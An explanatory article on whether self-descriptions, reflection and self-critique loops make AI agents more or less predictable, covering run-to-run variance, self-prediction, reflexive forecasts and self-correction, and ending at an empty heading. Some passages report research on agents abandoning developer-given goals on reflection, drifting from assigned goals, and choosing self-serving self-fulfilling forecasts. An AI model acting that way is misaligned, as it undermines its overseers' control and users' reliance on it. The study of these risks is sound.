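# Whether richer self-models make AI agents more erratic or more predictable

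## What is a self-model, and when is an agent erratic?

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a database query or an order to refund a customer. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes its next action. Many developers also give an agent some representation of itself. They describe the agent in its instructions, prompt it to review its own work, save its reflections for later use, or train it to predict its own behaviour.

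A *self-model* is any such representation that can inform what the agent does. Adding one could plausibly make an agent more predictable or more erratic. An agent with a clear account of what it is and how it tends to act might behave more consistently and surprise its users less. It might also talk itself out of correct answers, or spend a long task elaborating on its own character. Finding out which happens requires a careful definition of "erratic", because an agent can vary from run to run while staying on task, or defeat its own purpose in exactly the same way every time.

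### Why the same request gives different results

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score z, and a formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all tokens j

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens when lowered. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each naming an action. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with probability 0.20, asks for clarification with probability 0.14 and denies the request with probability 0.02. Software that always took the most likely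 token would look up the order every time, but software that samples according to these probabilities does something else in more than a third of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.87.

A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can make an agent send the case to a human supervisor. Every later step then starts from a different situation.

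Random draws are not the only source of variation between runs. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and small numerical effects of batching can shift the probabilities before any draw. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, ran each task five times on 15 models, and still found only modest agreement between runs. The context can also change even when the request stays the same. An agent reads retrieved documents, earlier tool results and its own memory along with the user's words, and a live database may return different results from one day to the next.

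Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers, even changes a person would hardly notice. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and paraphrases to standard test questions without changing the correct answers. For most of the open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download), these changes accounted for roughly half the variance in right and wrong answers, and differences in difficulty between questions accounted for the rest. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share from wording changes was above a quarter. They ran each version of a question only once, so some of that share may be sampling noise, and they treat it as an upper bound.

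The split also depends on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompt choice explained 36% of the variance in output quality but only 4% of the variance in output quantity. Randomness within a single model explained 11% of the variance in quality and 34% in quantity.

### Four kinds of self-model

The simplest self-model is a self-description in the prompt. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a workspace file for agents that run on this software, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. *Autoreflection* (2026) distinguishes three files: SOUL.md holds the agent's characteristics and loads at every activation, IDENTITY.md covers how the agent appears to the world, and MEMORY.md holds a history that the agent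 itself often compresses. An agent's *self-concept* is the part of its self-model that states what the agent is and what "I" refers to.

It matters whether the agent can edit its description. If it can, its output becomes part of its later instructions, and one small change can lead to another. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents and, in one experiment, varied only SOUL.md. It denied the agents permission to edit that file, to try to keep their personalities from drifting.

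*Reflection* is a step in which a model examines its own output, reasoning or past attempts. It produces a thin self-model, which represents what the agent did and perhaps why, but little about what the agent is. A *self-critique loop* consists of repeated rounds of criticism and revision, and the source of the criticism matters a great deal. In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model has no outside evidence about whether its answer was right, while *grounded feedback* provides such evidence, for instance a failed test or an error message.

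An agent can also store its reflections and read them before later attempts, as in Reflexion, a method from 2023. Developers can build a self-model into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, either by teaching the model statements about itself or by rewarding it for correctly predicting its own behaviour. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts verbal feedback by how long it lasts. Whether a self-assessment is sound or mistaken, a critique during a task redirects only that episode, a stored lesson carries over to later episodes, and feedback used in training shapes all future interactions.

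None of this requires *introspection*, which means reporting on one's own internal states through access that an outside observer lacks. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, count self-modelling as successful whenever a model's account of its behaviour matches the behaviour, wherever the account came from. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a much stricter standard. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That dependence must run inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, and putting the state into words is not enough to show this.

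If a model describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because training taught it that sentence, the description meets the requirement of accuracy but not that of causal dependence. If a model infers from its own odd replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, it has learned something true and useful, but anyone else could have learned the same thing by reading those replies.

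*Metacognition* also overlaps with both terms. It means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, for example by judging one's confidence and checking an answer when confidence is low. An agent might do this well from outward cues alone. Conversely, a stable self-description is weak evidence of stable behavior. Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that an agent can say the right things about itself while the constraints behind those statements are not all active together when it selects an action.

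### Measuring steadiness

*Run-to-run variance* is how much an agent's behaviour differs when it meets the same situation again. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Sensitivity to irrelevant wording needs a separate measurement, because this definition doesn't specify whether two phrasings of one request count as the same situation.

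Suppose an agent handles a refund request that customers phrase in two equally common ways. Under one wording it grants the refund in 90% of runs, under the other in 50%. The total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = mean of the variances within wordings + variance of the means between wordings

The variances within the two wordings are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average 0.17. The refund rates, 0.9 and 0.5, are each 0.2 from their average of 0.7, so the variance between wordings is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance is 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3.

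Most of this agent's unsteadiness is therefore variation between runs that use the same wording. Standardising the request form on one wording, picked at random, would remove 0.04 of the variance on average, but the first wording would lower the variance to 0.09 and the second would raise it to 0.25. Testing each wording once would not separate the two parts of the variance, because the two runs would disagree half the time, just as often as two runs under the 50% wording do.

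*Forecastability* is how well the agent itself, or an observer, can say in advance what the agent will do. It depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an observer states the probability of a refund, and the penalty is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome. The expected penalty is at least 0.21 if the observer doesn't know the wording and at least 0.17 if they do. An agent with zero variance can also be hard to forecast. If an agent granted refunds according to the last digit of the order number, it would make the same decision on a given order every time, but anyone who hadn't discovered the rule would struggle to predict its decisions.

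Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between calibration and discrimination in an agent's forecasts of its own success. A calibrated agent completes, for example, 80% of the tasks it is 80% confident about, while discrimination means that the agent is more confident about its successes than about its failures. Any forecast also needs to be compared with a baseline. Zeng and colleagues note that if only 5% of edits change a model's answers, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting no change.

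*Drift* adds time. It is gradual movement away from an agent's usual behaviour or assigned task over a long interaction. The narrower term "goal drift", in Arike and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, covers departures from the goal in the original instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measure it in a simulated trading task by where the agent's money sits at each step:

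drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money working against it) / total budget

An agent with everything invested in line with its goal scores 0, one with everything invested against it scores 1, and an even split scores 0.5. Most of the newer models tested stayed near zero for 30 steps under pressure to change course, but several drifted when they took over a run in which a weaker model had already drifted. An agent can drift without varying from run to run, since every run might shift in the same direction at the same pace. An *attractor* is a pattern of behaviour that long interactions settle into from many different starting points.

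### Steady and useless

An agent that sends the same malformed command to a database forever has zero run-to-run variance and is easy to predict, but it accomplishes nothing. It is *looping*, which means repeating an action, thought or phrase without progress. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The looping agent never succeeds, so it would score a perfect 1. Their example of an inconsistent agent, which approves an identical refund request in three out of five attempts, scores 0.04.

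Measures of error can mislead in the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, which reflects consistent mistakes, and variance, which reflects inconsistent ones. It calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". When that share is zero, any mistakes the model makes are consistent, but the total error may still be large.

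Real agents do something close to this. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a record of a tool call that had just failed, including the error message. Among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan traced 83% of the underlying effect to the presence of the call's text in the context, which the models tended to copy. What the message said about failure had little influence. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again produced even more exact repetition, because an agent that always takes its most likely action will take the same action again in an identical context.

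These models are far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents, so the rates may not carry over. But in this case the agent became more repetitive and less useful at the same time, which is a clear example of *self-undermining action*, an action that defeats the agent's own assigned goal. Other examples are discarding a correct answer and abandoning a task the agent could have finished.

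Steadiness, forecastability and success therefore need separate scores. If a self-description made the refund agent refuse everyone, its variance would fall from 0.21 to zero, but customers who were owed refunds would be worse off.

### What a fair test has to hold equal

Self-models usually require extra computation, and extra computation changes behaviour by itself. If the refund agent decides three times independently under its 90% wording and acts on the majority, it grants the refund in 97.2% of cases, and its variance drops from 0.09 to about 0.03 without any reflection. Under the 50% wording the vote changes nothing, so the gap between wordings widens, and the between-wording variance rises from 0.04 to about 0.056. An experimenter who compared a reflecting agent with a single unreflective run could easily credit reflection with gains that a majority vote over three unreflective runs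 would also have produced.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of error as models reasoned longer, so an agent that reflects could look erratic merely because it writes more.

Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that three rounds of criticism and revision take seven calls to the model, so they should be compared with independent attempts that generate the same total number of tokens, with a vote over the answers. On mathematics problems with models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the seven methods tested reliably beat voting.

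Voting controls for the amount of computation, but it does not isolate the effect of the self-directed content, because it also changes the procedure. To isolate that effect, the comparison agent should receive similar text in the same place, without the relevant content. In the control experiments of *SRPO* (2026), a training method built on a model's reflections, a model scored 65.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems without reflections, 66.5% with reflections of matching length from unrelated problems, and 73.3% with reflections on the problem at hand. Almost all of the gain came from the content of the reflections, not the added length. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also reports a benefit from explicit criticism, with one small model rising from 55.6% to 58.0% on a mathematics benchmark, but adding or removing a critique step does not in itself keep the amount of text equal.

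*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) applied the placebo idea to agents with an assigned character. Its simulated traders had mandates such as preserving capital. Some received the mandate once, some received it again at every step, and some received regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. Comparison with the boilerplate group indicated that the effect of repeating the mandate came from its content, not from its place near the end of the prompt. In calm markets, the reminders helped cautious agents keep to their mandates but made aggressive agents behave worse.

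## Why might modelling itself steady an agent, or unsettle it?

Training a system to predict itself may push it to become simpler, because simple systems are easier to predict. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a self-model to steady an agent. But an agent that reads a forecast of its own behaviour may react in a way that makes the forecast wrong, and an agent that reconsiders its aims may end up changing them.

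### Networks that predict their own activity

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) had small networks classify an image or a text and also output the activations of some of their own hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output.

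Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it is doing. The loss here had two parts:

loss = w_c × (classification loss) + w_s × (1/n) Σ (â(i) − a(i))²

The a(i) are the n true activations, the â(i) are the network's predictions of them, and w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Training can change both â and a, so a network can lower its prediction error by predicting better or by becoming easier to predict. Suppose a network has one activation, a, and predicts it as k × a. The squared error is (k − 1)²a². Training can reduce this by moving k towards 1, which makes the prediction accurate, or by moving a towards 0, which leaves almost nothing to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected networks to simplify themselves in this way, so that part of learning a self-model would be "learning to make oneself modelable".

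The researchers used three standard tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), sorting small colour photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), and judging whether film reviews are positive or negative (IMDB). They trained each version of a network ten times from different random starting points. Before measuring complexity, they removed the extra outputs so that all the networks they compared had the same structure.

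One measure of complexity was the spread of the weights in the final layer. An input with a weight near zero has little effect on the output, so a narrow spread around zero suggests that the network relies on fewer connections.

The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), reflects how many independent changes to the weights would hurt performance. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v. If its loss is u² + v², moving either weight away from zero increases the loss, and the settings with a loss below some small ε cover an area of πε. If the loss is u², v has no effect, and the area, for v within a fixed range, shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of ε. The RLCT is the power of ε in each area, which is 1 for u² + v² and ½ for u². A lower value means that the network has fewer effective parameters.

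Premakumar and colleagues had to estimate the RLCT by sampling weights near the trained ones. They chose the sampler's settings partly by looking at loss curves, and one diagnostic of the sampling was lower than they expected. The ranking of the networks is therefore more trustworthy than the exact RLCT values.

Self-modelling lowered both the RLCT and the spread of the final-layer weights on all three tasks. Giving it more weight generally strengthened the effect. On IMDB, both fell further at a self-modelling weight of 500 than at 100. On CIFAR-10, the RLCT fell steadily as the weight rose from 0.5 to 2. The spread did not fall steadily, but it stayed below that of the ordinary network. Accuracy changed little in most cases and improved slightly on IMDB.

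The exceptions were the smallest digit classifiers. Networks with 64 or 128 hidden units and a self-modelling weight of 20 or 50 often failed to learn the digits at all, so the pressure to be predictable can evidently keep a network from learning its main task. The RLCT estimates for these networks were meaningless because training had not reached a minimum of the loss.

It is also unclear how much self-modelling took place. In the digit classifiers, the hidden layer fed directly into the output layer that had to predict it, so the network could predict perfectly just by copying. In a later post, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the team reported that the relevant weights moved towards plain copying but did not reach it. A commenter suggested that a network might guess zero for every activation and then shrink its activations to match. An ordinary penalty on large activations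 would have the same effect without any self-model. The team replied that the pressure from self-prediction also depends on how activations vary together, but agreed that a comparison with an ordinary penalty was worth running and said they would add it to their plans. Another commenter thought that the extra task might just use up spare capacity, which would explain why the smallest networks broke down.

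### Being easier for others to predict

If self-modelling makes a system simpler, it might also make the system easier for others to predict. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested this in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a transformer's input influences its processing. According to attention schema theory, which Graziano developed, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control attention and to understand other people. Farrell and colleagues gave some image classifiers an artificial version of this model by training them to predict their own final attention pattern, a task that made up 5% of the training objective.

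In the first experiment, one network (the sender) classified images while the researchers recorded its attention patterns. Another network (the receiver) then learned to tell real patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender has no schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

The sender's schema mattered much more than the receiver's. Networks with and without schemas classified images about equally well, including after retraining on new categories, so the advantage did not come from a general gain in ability.

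But the senders differed in more than self-prediction. The schema networks also had a component that switched some attention scores off entirely, and the researchers recorded attention after this step, so only these networks' recordings contained the resulting zeros. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled copy, whether or not the network that produced it can predict it. Testing a network with the switching component but no prediction task would have separated the two explanations.

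In another experiment, two agents painted an image together. On each turn they chose pixels at the same time, without seeing each other's current choice, and received a shared reward:

reward = 0.5 × (newly painted pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × (pixels both chose))

Pairs in which both agents had schemas earned 2.04 on average, with an average overlap of 54.5 pixels. Mixed pairs earned 1.91 and overlapped by 54.9 pixels, while pairs without schemas earned 1.76 and overlapped by 57.8 pixels. In the mixed pairs, the agent with a schema learned to paint few pixels, while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the schema had made that agent easier for its partner to predict. That could be right, but an agent that paints little also leaves its partner more room, which the partner could use without predicting anything.

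Even if the interpretation is correct, it covers only how well a partner that trained alongside the agent can predict the agent's choices. The agent might still choose differently in repeated runs.

### From small classifiers to language models

Evidence that self-modelling makes a classifier simpler is only weak evidence that it makes an agent steadier. An ordinary trained classifier gives the same label every time it sees the same input, with or without a self-model. Its run-to-run variance is already zero, so the experiments on digits, photographs and reviews could not have shown a reduction.

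A simple network can also produce very unsteady behaviour. A network that ignores its input and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two actions is about as simple as a network can be, yet an agent that samples its actions from those probabilities varies as much as possible. Moreover, the classifiers predicted activations from the same pass through the network, whereas an agent that forecasts its behaviour has to predict something that has not happened yet.

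Researchers have tried related ideas in language models, though the methods differ too much to count as replications. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) added a module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small model they used to classify text. The module compresses attention scores into a limited set of learned patterns and reconstructs the scores from them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. The other gains on their language tasks were below one percentage point, and some were too small to distinguish from chance. Across five training runs of each version, the spread in scores fell on some tasks and rose on others, so there is no consistent sign that the module made training steadier.

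*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to self-prediction over time. The researchers trained transformers to predict their own next hidden state (the final layer's activations) from the current hidden state and the next token. On random taxi routes through Manhattan, the self-predicting model's hidden states used the equivalent of 52.7 dimensions, compared with 160.1 for an ordinary transformer. When the researchers replaced the model's predicted turn with a random legal one 75% of the time, the self-predicting model completed 95% of routes validly, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

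Most of this improvement didn't require a self-model. A transformer trained to predict several future tokens, rather than its own states, used 57.7 dimensions and also completed 95% of the detour routes. But the self-predicting model behaved more consistently when two different routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination. It continued both in the same way in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model and 64% for the one that predicted several tokens. This is a modest gain on an artificial task, but it suggests that predicting one's own states can make behaviour depend less on irrelevant history.

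The benefits were small in ordinary language modelling. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best self-predicting model averaged 59.2% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8% for a model trained the ordinary way. The self-predicting model was slightly worse at predicting the next token in text like its training data.

Teoh and colleagues also stopped the prediction error from directly adjusting the state being predicted, to keep the model from collapsing into states that are easy to predict but carry little information. Premakumar and colleagues' explanation relies on this kind of direct adjustment. Under Teoh and colleagues' method, hidden states can still become more predictable because training alters the state from which each prediction starts, but the prediction error no longer directly pushes the state being predicted to become simpler.

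A strong reward for self-predictability might discourage the kind of computation that makes an agent useful, much as it stopped the smallest digit classifiers from learning digits. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' hidden states are hard to predict when the models work on code or literature, or learn a new pattern from examples in the prompt. The states are easy to predict when the models recite memorised sequences or process random data.

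### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can predict its activations without reading the prediction. But when an agent writes a forecast of its next action into its own context, it reads the forecast, which then becomes one of the causes of the action. One agent did this on a long run when it tested such a forecast.

The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a customer-support agent writes down the probability p that it will escalate a case, reads the number, and then escalates with probability

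f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

A forecast of 0 leads to an actual probability of 0.2, and a forecast of 1 leads to 0.7. Both forecasts are wrong once the agent has read them. A correct forecast must satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. This is a *fixed point*, a value the function returns unchanged. If the agent starts at 0 and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, it gets 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The gap to 0.4 halves each time, so six revisions bring the forecast within 0.01.

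Now suppose the agent tends to go against its forecast:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

The fixed point is 0.5, but an agent that starts with a forecast of 0 revises it to 0.9, then 0.18, 0.756 and about 0.295. Each revision overshoots the fixed point and shrinks the gap by only a fifth, so the agent needs 18 revisions to come within 0.01. If it stops early, its behaviour depends heavily on when it stopped. It escalates with probability 0.18 after one revision, when its forecast is 0.9, and with probability 0.756 after two, when its forecast is 0.18. Extra reflection would make this agent more erratic if the number of revisions varied from run to run.

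If an agent's behaviour responds linearly to its own forecast, repeated forecasting settles on one value when the slope is between −1 and 1. At a slope of −1, as in f(p) = 1 − p, an agent that first forecasts 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, even though 0.5 would be a correct forecast. If the agent must forecast yes or no and always does the opposite of its forecast, no correct forecast exists.

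An agent's behaviour can still vary widely after it finds a fixed point. At a fixed point of 0.4, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25. The agent's forecast of its own behaviour is perfectly calibrated, but it barely helps anyone predict what the agent will do this time.

Economists met this problem long before language models existed. A forecaster who announces how people will behave may change their behaviour, and a revised forecast may change it again. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote in *Reflexive Prediction* that this apparently endless regress had led people to believe that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible. In 1954, they showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that it need not be, as did Herbert Simon in the same year.

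They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is easy to see for a single probability. Suppose f(p) always lies between 0 and 1 and changes without jumps. Then f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where the forecast is correct. The theorem doesn't apply to the contrarian agent because its response jumps between yes and no.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists under these conditions, but not that a forecaster can reach it by repeated revision. The conditions can also fail in less contrived cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

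More than one forecast can also be correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would prove correct, because the first would discourage investors and the second would encourage them. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, but unstable. If an agent's forecasts about itself worked similarly, two runs with slightly different first guesses could settle into opposite habits, each confirming its own forecast, though the agent would look steady and well calibrated within each run.

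Heitzig mainly worries that a capable system could choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast suited it. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. In simple cases, the set is the range between the probability without any forecast and the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. If the first support agent escalated with probability 0.2 when it saw no forecast, its range would be 0.2 to 0.4.

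Research on *performative prediction* studies the same feedback in machine learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank that starts to predict credit risk automatically. Customers change their finances to get better scores, so the predictions stop working. The survey describes a cycle in which using a model changes the data, and developers have to retrain it. Training a language model to predict itself could set off the same cycle, since the training may change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict.

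How much this matters depends on how much the behaviour changes. Zeng and colleagues mostly trained models to predict how they had behaved before training began. A model trained this way gains nothing by simplifying its behaviour, because the correct answers stay the same. When the researchers periodically updated the answers to match the model's current behaviour, the results did not change significantly, which suggests that the feedback was weak. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) likewise links a closer match between self-predictions and the behaviour they were trained on to smaller shifts in that behaviour during training.

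An agent can avoid the feedback by forecasting something that the forecast cannot affect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that such a target has a single correct forecast. If a forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which action someone takes, the forecaster can predict the outcome of each possible action separately. The support agent could estimate how satisfied the customer would be after an escalation and after a refund. Making these estimates would not affect their accuracy, but the agent would still not have predicted which action it will take.

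An observer could also hide the forecast from the agent. But if the agent later reads it, Heitzig's objection to a related proposal applies: the forecast was made on the assumption that nobody would see it, so it describes a situation that no longer exists.

The support agent's numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in real agents depends on how strongly they respond to what they have written about themselves. The small models that Gumaan tested tended to copy actions already in their context. If larger agents treat written forecasts the same way, most of their forecasts will be self-fulfilling rather than self-defeating. The agents would then be more likely to repeat their behaviour than to oscillate, and a mistaken forecast could lead to a lasting bad habit.

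### Reconsidering one's aims

Examining its own goals can also unsettle an agent. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that the skills needed for long tasks could lead an agent to abandon the goals its developers gave it. They call this "CPC-destabilization", where CPC stands for "counterfactual priority change".

The argument starts with ordinary planning. Imagine an agent whose goals form a stack:

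1. Help the user.
2. Find out why the user's sales fell.
3. Analyse the regional sales data.
4. Repair a broken spreadsheet import.

If the agent comes across a clean copy of the data, it should drop the repair and return to the analysis. Lucassen and colleagues call this "stepping back". Stepping back too early wastes time working out the same plan again, while doing it too late wastes time on a plan the agent would have dropped if it had reconsidered. They say an agent should ideally step back when rebuilding the plan from some level of the stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next.

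They expect more capable agents to come closer to this ideal and to apply it at every level of the stack. Suppose an agent would change one of its highest goals if it examined that goal carefully. Rebuilding the plan from the top would then change what it does next, so an agent that follows the rule will examine the goal and replace it. Until then the agent may have seemed perfectly steady, because it had never examined that goal.

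This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that learning when to abandon a tactic also teaches an agent to question its purpose. An agent might instead learn to revise any plan or subgoal but treat the user's request as fixed. Lucassen and colleagues acknowledge that they are speculating about how general the skill has to be. The second assumption is that the agent would abandon its goals if it examined them. If it kept them instead, stepping back could make it steadier, since it would return to the same goals each time and drop only the plans that no longer served them.

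They tested the two parts of the argument separately on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. To study stepping back, they gave the models quadratic equations that could not be solved by factoring, told them to try factoring first, and recorded when each model switched to the quadratic formula. They also interrupted the written reasoning at regular intervals to ask the model whether it should switch. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it actually switched, roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. However, the result depends partly on how the question was worded. The researchers arbitrarily chose one of several versions that had passed their checks but produced noticeably different answers.

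To study whether a model would revise its preferences, the researchers asked models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original card. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a remaining cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

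Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more willing to give up unstable preferences once they notice them. But the result can also support the view that self-modelling steadies an agent, because an agent without cyclic preferences makes more consistent choices. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether GPT-4 was moving towards stable preferences that still allowed human control or towards preferences that would not. The result also comes only from the models' answers about whether they would remove a cycle, and a ranking of playing cards is a poor proxy for a commitment to help a user.

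Another experiment tested how well models revise a plan as evidence comes in. The models repeatedly chose among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently better than the others, and none reliably settled on the best lever. In early trials, some models pulled the same lever every turn because its first payout looked high, without reconsidering, until the researchers told them to try all three.

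These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They compared only two models, an older and a newer one from the same company, which is too few to establish a trend, and both are several generations behind current systems. Menon and colleagues' trading simulation used newer models, but it measured whether they would keep to a goal under pressure, not what they would do if they questioned whether the goal was worth pursuing.

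## Do models answer more reliably after reviewing their own work?

The simplest way to make a model examine itself is to ask it to check its answer. The model may then correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy rises or falls depending on which happens more often, and it can stay the same even as individual answers keep changing.

### How a self-critique loop works

Madaan and colleagues described the standard version in *Self-Refine* (2023). The same model does all the writing, under a different prompt at each stage, and needs no extra training:

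1. The model reads the task and writes a first answer.
2. It reads the task and the answer, and writes feedback on what to improve.
3. It reads the task, the answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the loop reaches a set number of rounds or the answer stops improving.

In this form the loop is intrinsic self-correction. It would have grounded feedback if the software also ran the model's code at step 2 and added any failed tests to the prompt. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable outside feedback. They also found that many papers lacked suitable experiments for their research questions.

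Outside feedback does not guarantee that a model will recover from an error. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined how models handle errors while calling software tools. GPT-4o's recovery rate ranged from 17% to 54%, depending on the set of tasks.

### A model with two states

Suppose a model has accuracy A before a review. Let k be the chance that a right answer survives the review, and r the chance that the review repairs a wrong one. Then

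next accuracy = kA + r(1 − A)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use this equation. They call k the Confidence Level and r the Critique Score. If both stay constant from round to round, accuracy settles where the next value equals the current one:

limit = r / (1 − k + r)

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by k − r. The table shows two invented models that both start at 80% accuracy and keep 95% of their right answers, but correct different shares of their wrong ones.

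| | r = 0.10 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| After 1 round | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| After 2 rounds | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 72.6% | 85.1% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 85.7% |

If a model is 80% accurate and reviewing its work spoils 5% of its right answers, the review must fix more than 20% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy, because there are four right answers for every wrong one. At 95% accuracy, it must fix more than 95% of them. The more accurate a model already is, the less often its reviews can spoil right answers without lowering its overall accuracy.

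Answers keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. With r = 0.10, each further round turns 3.3% of all answers from right to wrong and another 3.3% from wrong to right, so about 7% change while accuracy stays at 67%. With r = 0.30, nearly 9% change each round, because a reviewer that repairs more answers also leaves more right answers that later rounds can turn wrong.

Reviewing could also affect run-to-run variance. If every question had the same k and r, the variance in whether an answer is right would start at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and approach 0.22 for the weaker reviewer and 0.12 for the stronger one. But real questions differ, so average accuracy doesn't determine this variance. A model that always got the same two thirds of its questions right would average 67%, like the weaker reviewer, but whether each answer was right would not vary between runs.

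Yang and colleagues tested the equation on eight models and eight datasets over five rounds. In each round, they gave the model the question again along with its previous answer. They estimated k and r from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the accuracies they then measured. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, as the equation predicts. They call the limit an "upper bound", which fits the cases where accuracy rises, but the equation also allows accuracy to start above the limit and fall towards it.

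Treating k and r as constant is a simplification. If a loop fixes the easy mistakes first, the remaining ones are harder, and r should drop. Yang and colleagues found both stable enough in their tests, but they did not test review with outside feedback, and they acknowledge that self-correction may be much more complex.

### Repairs and losses in practice

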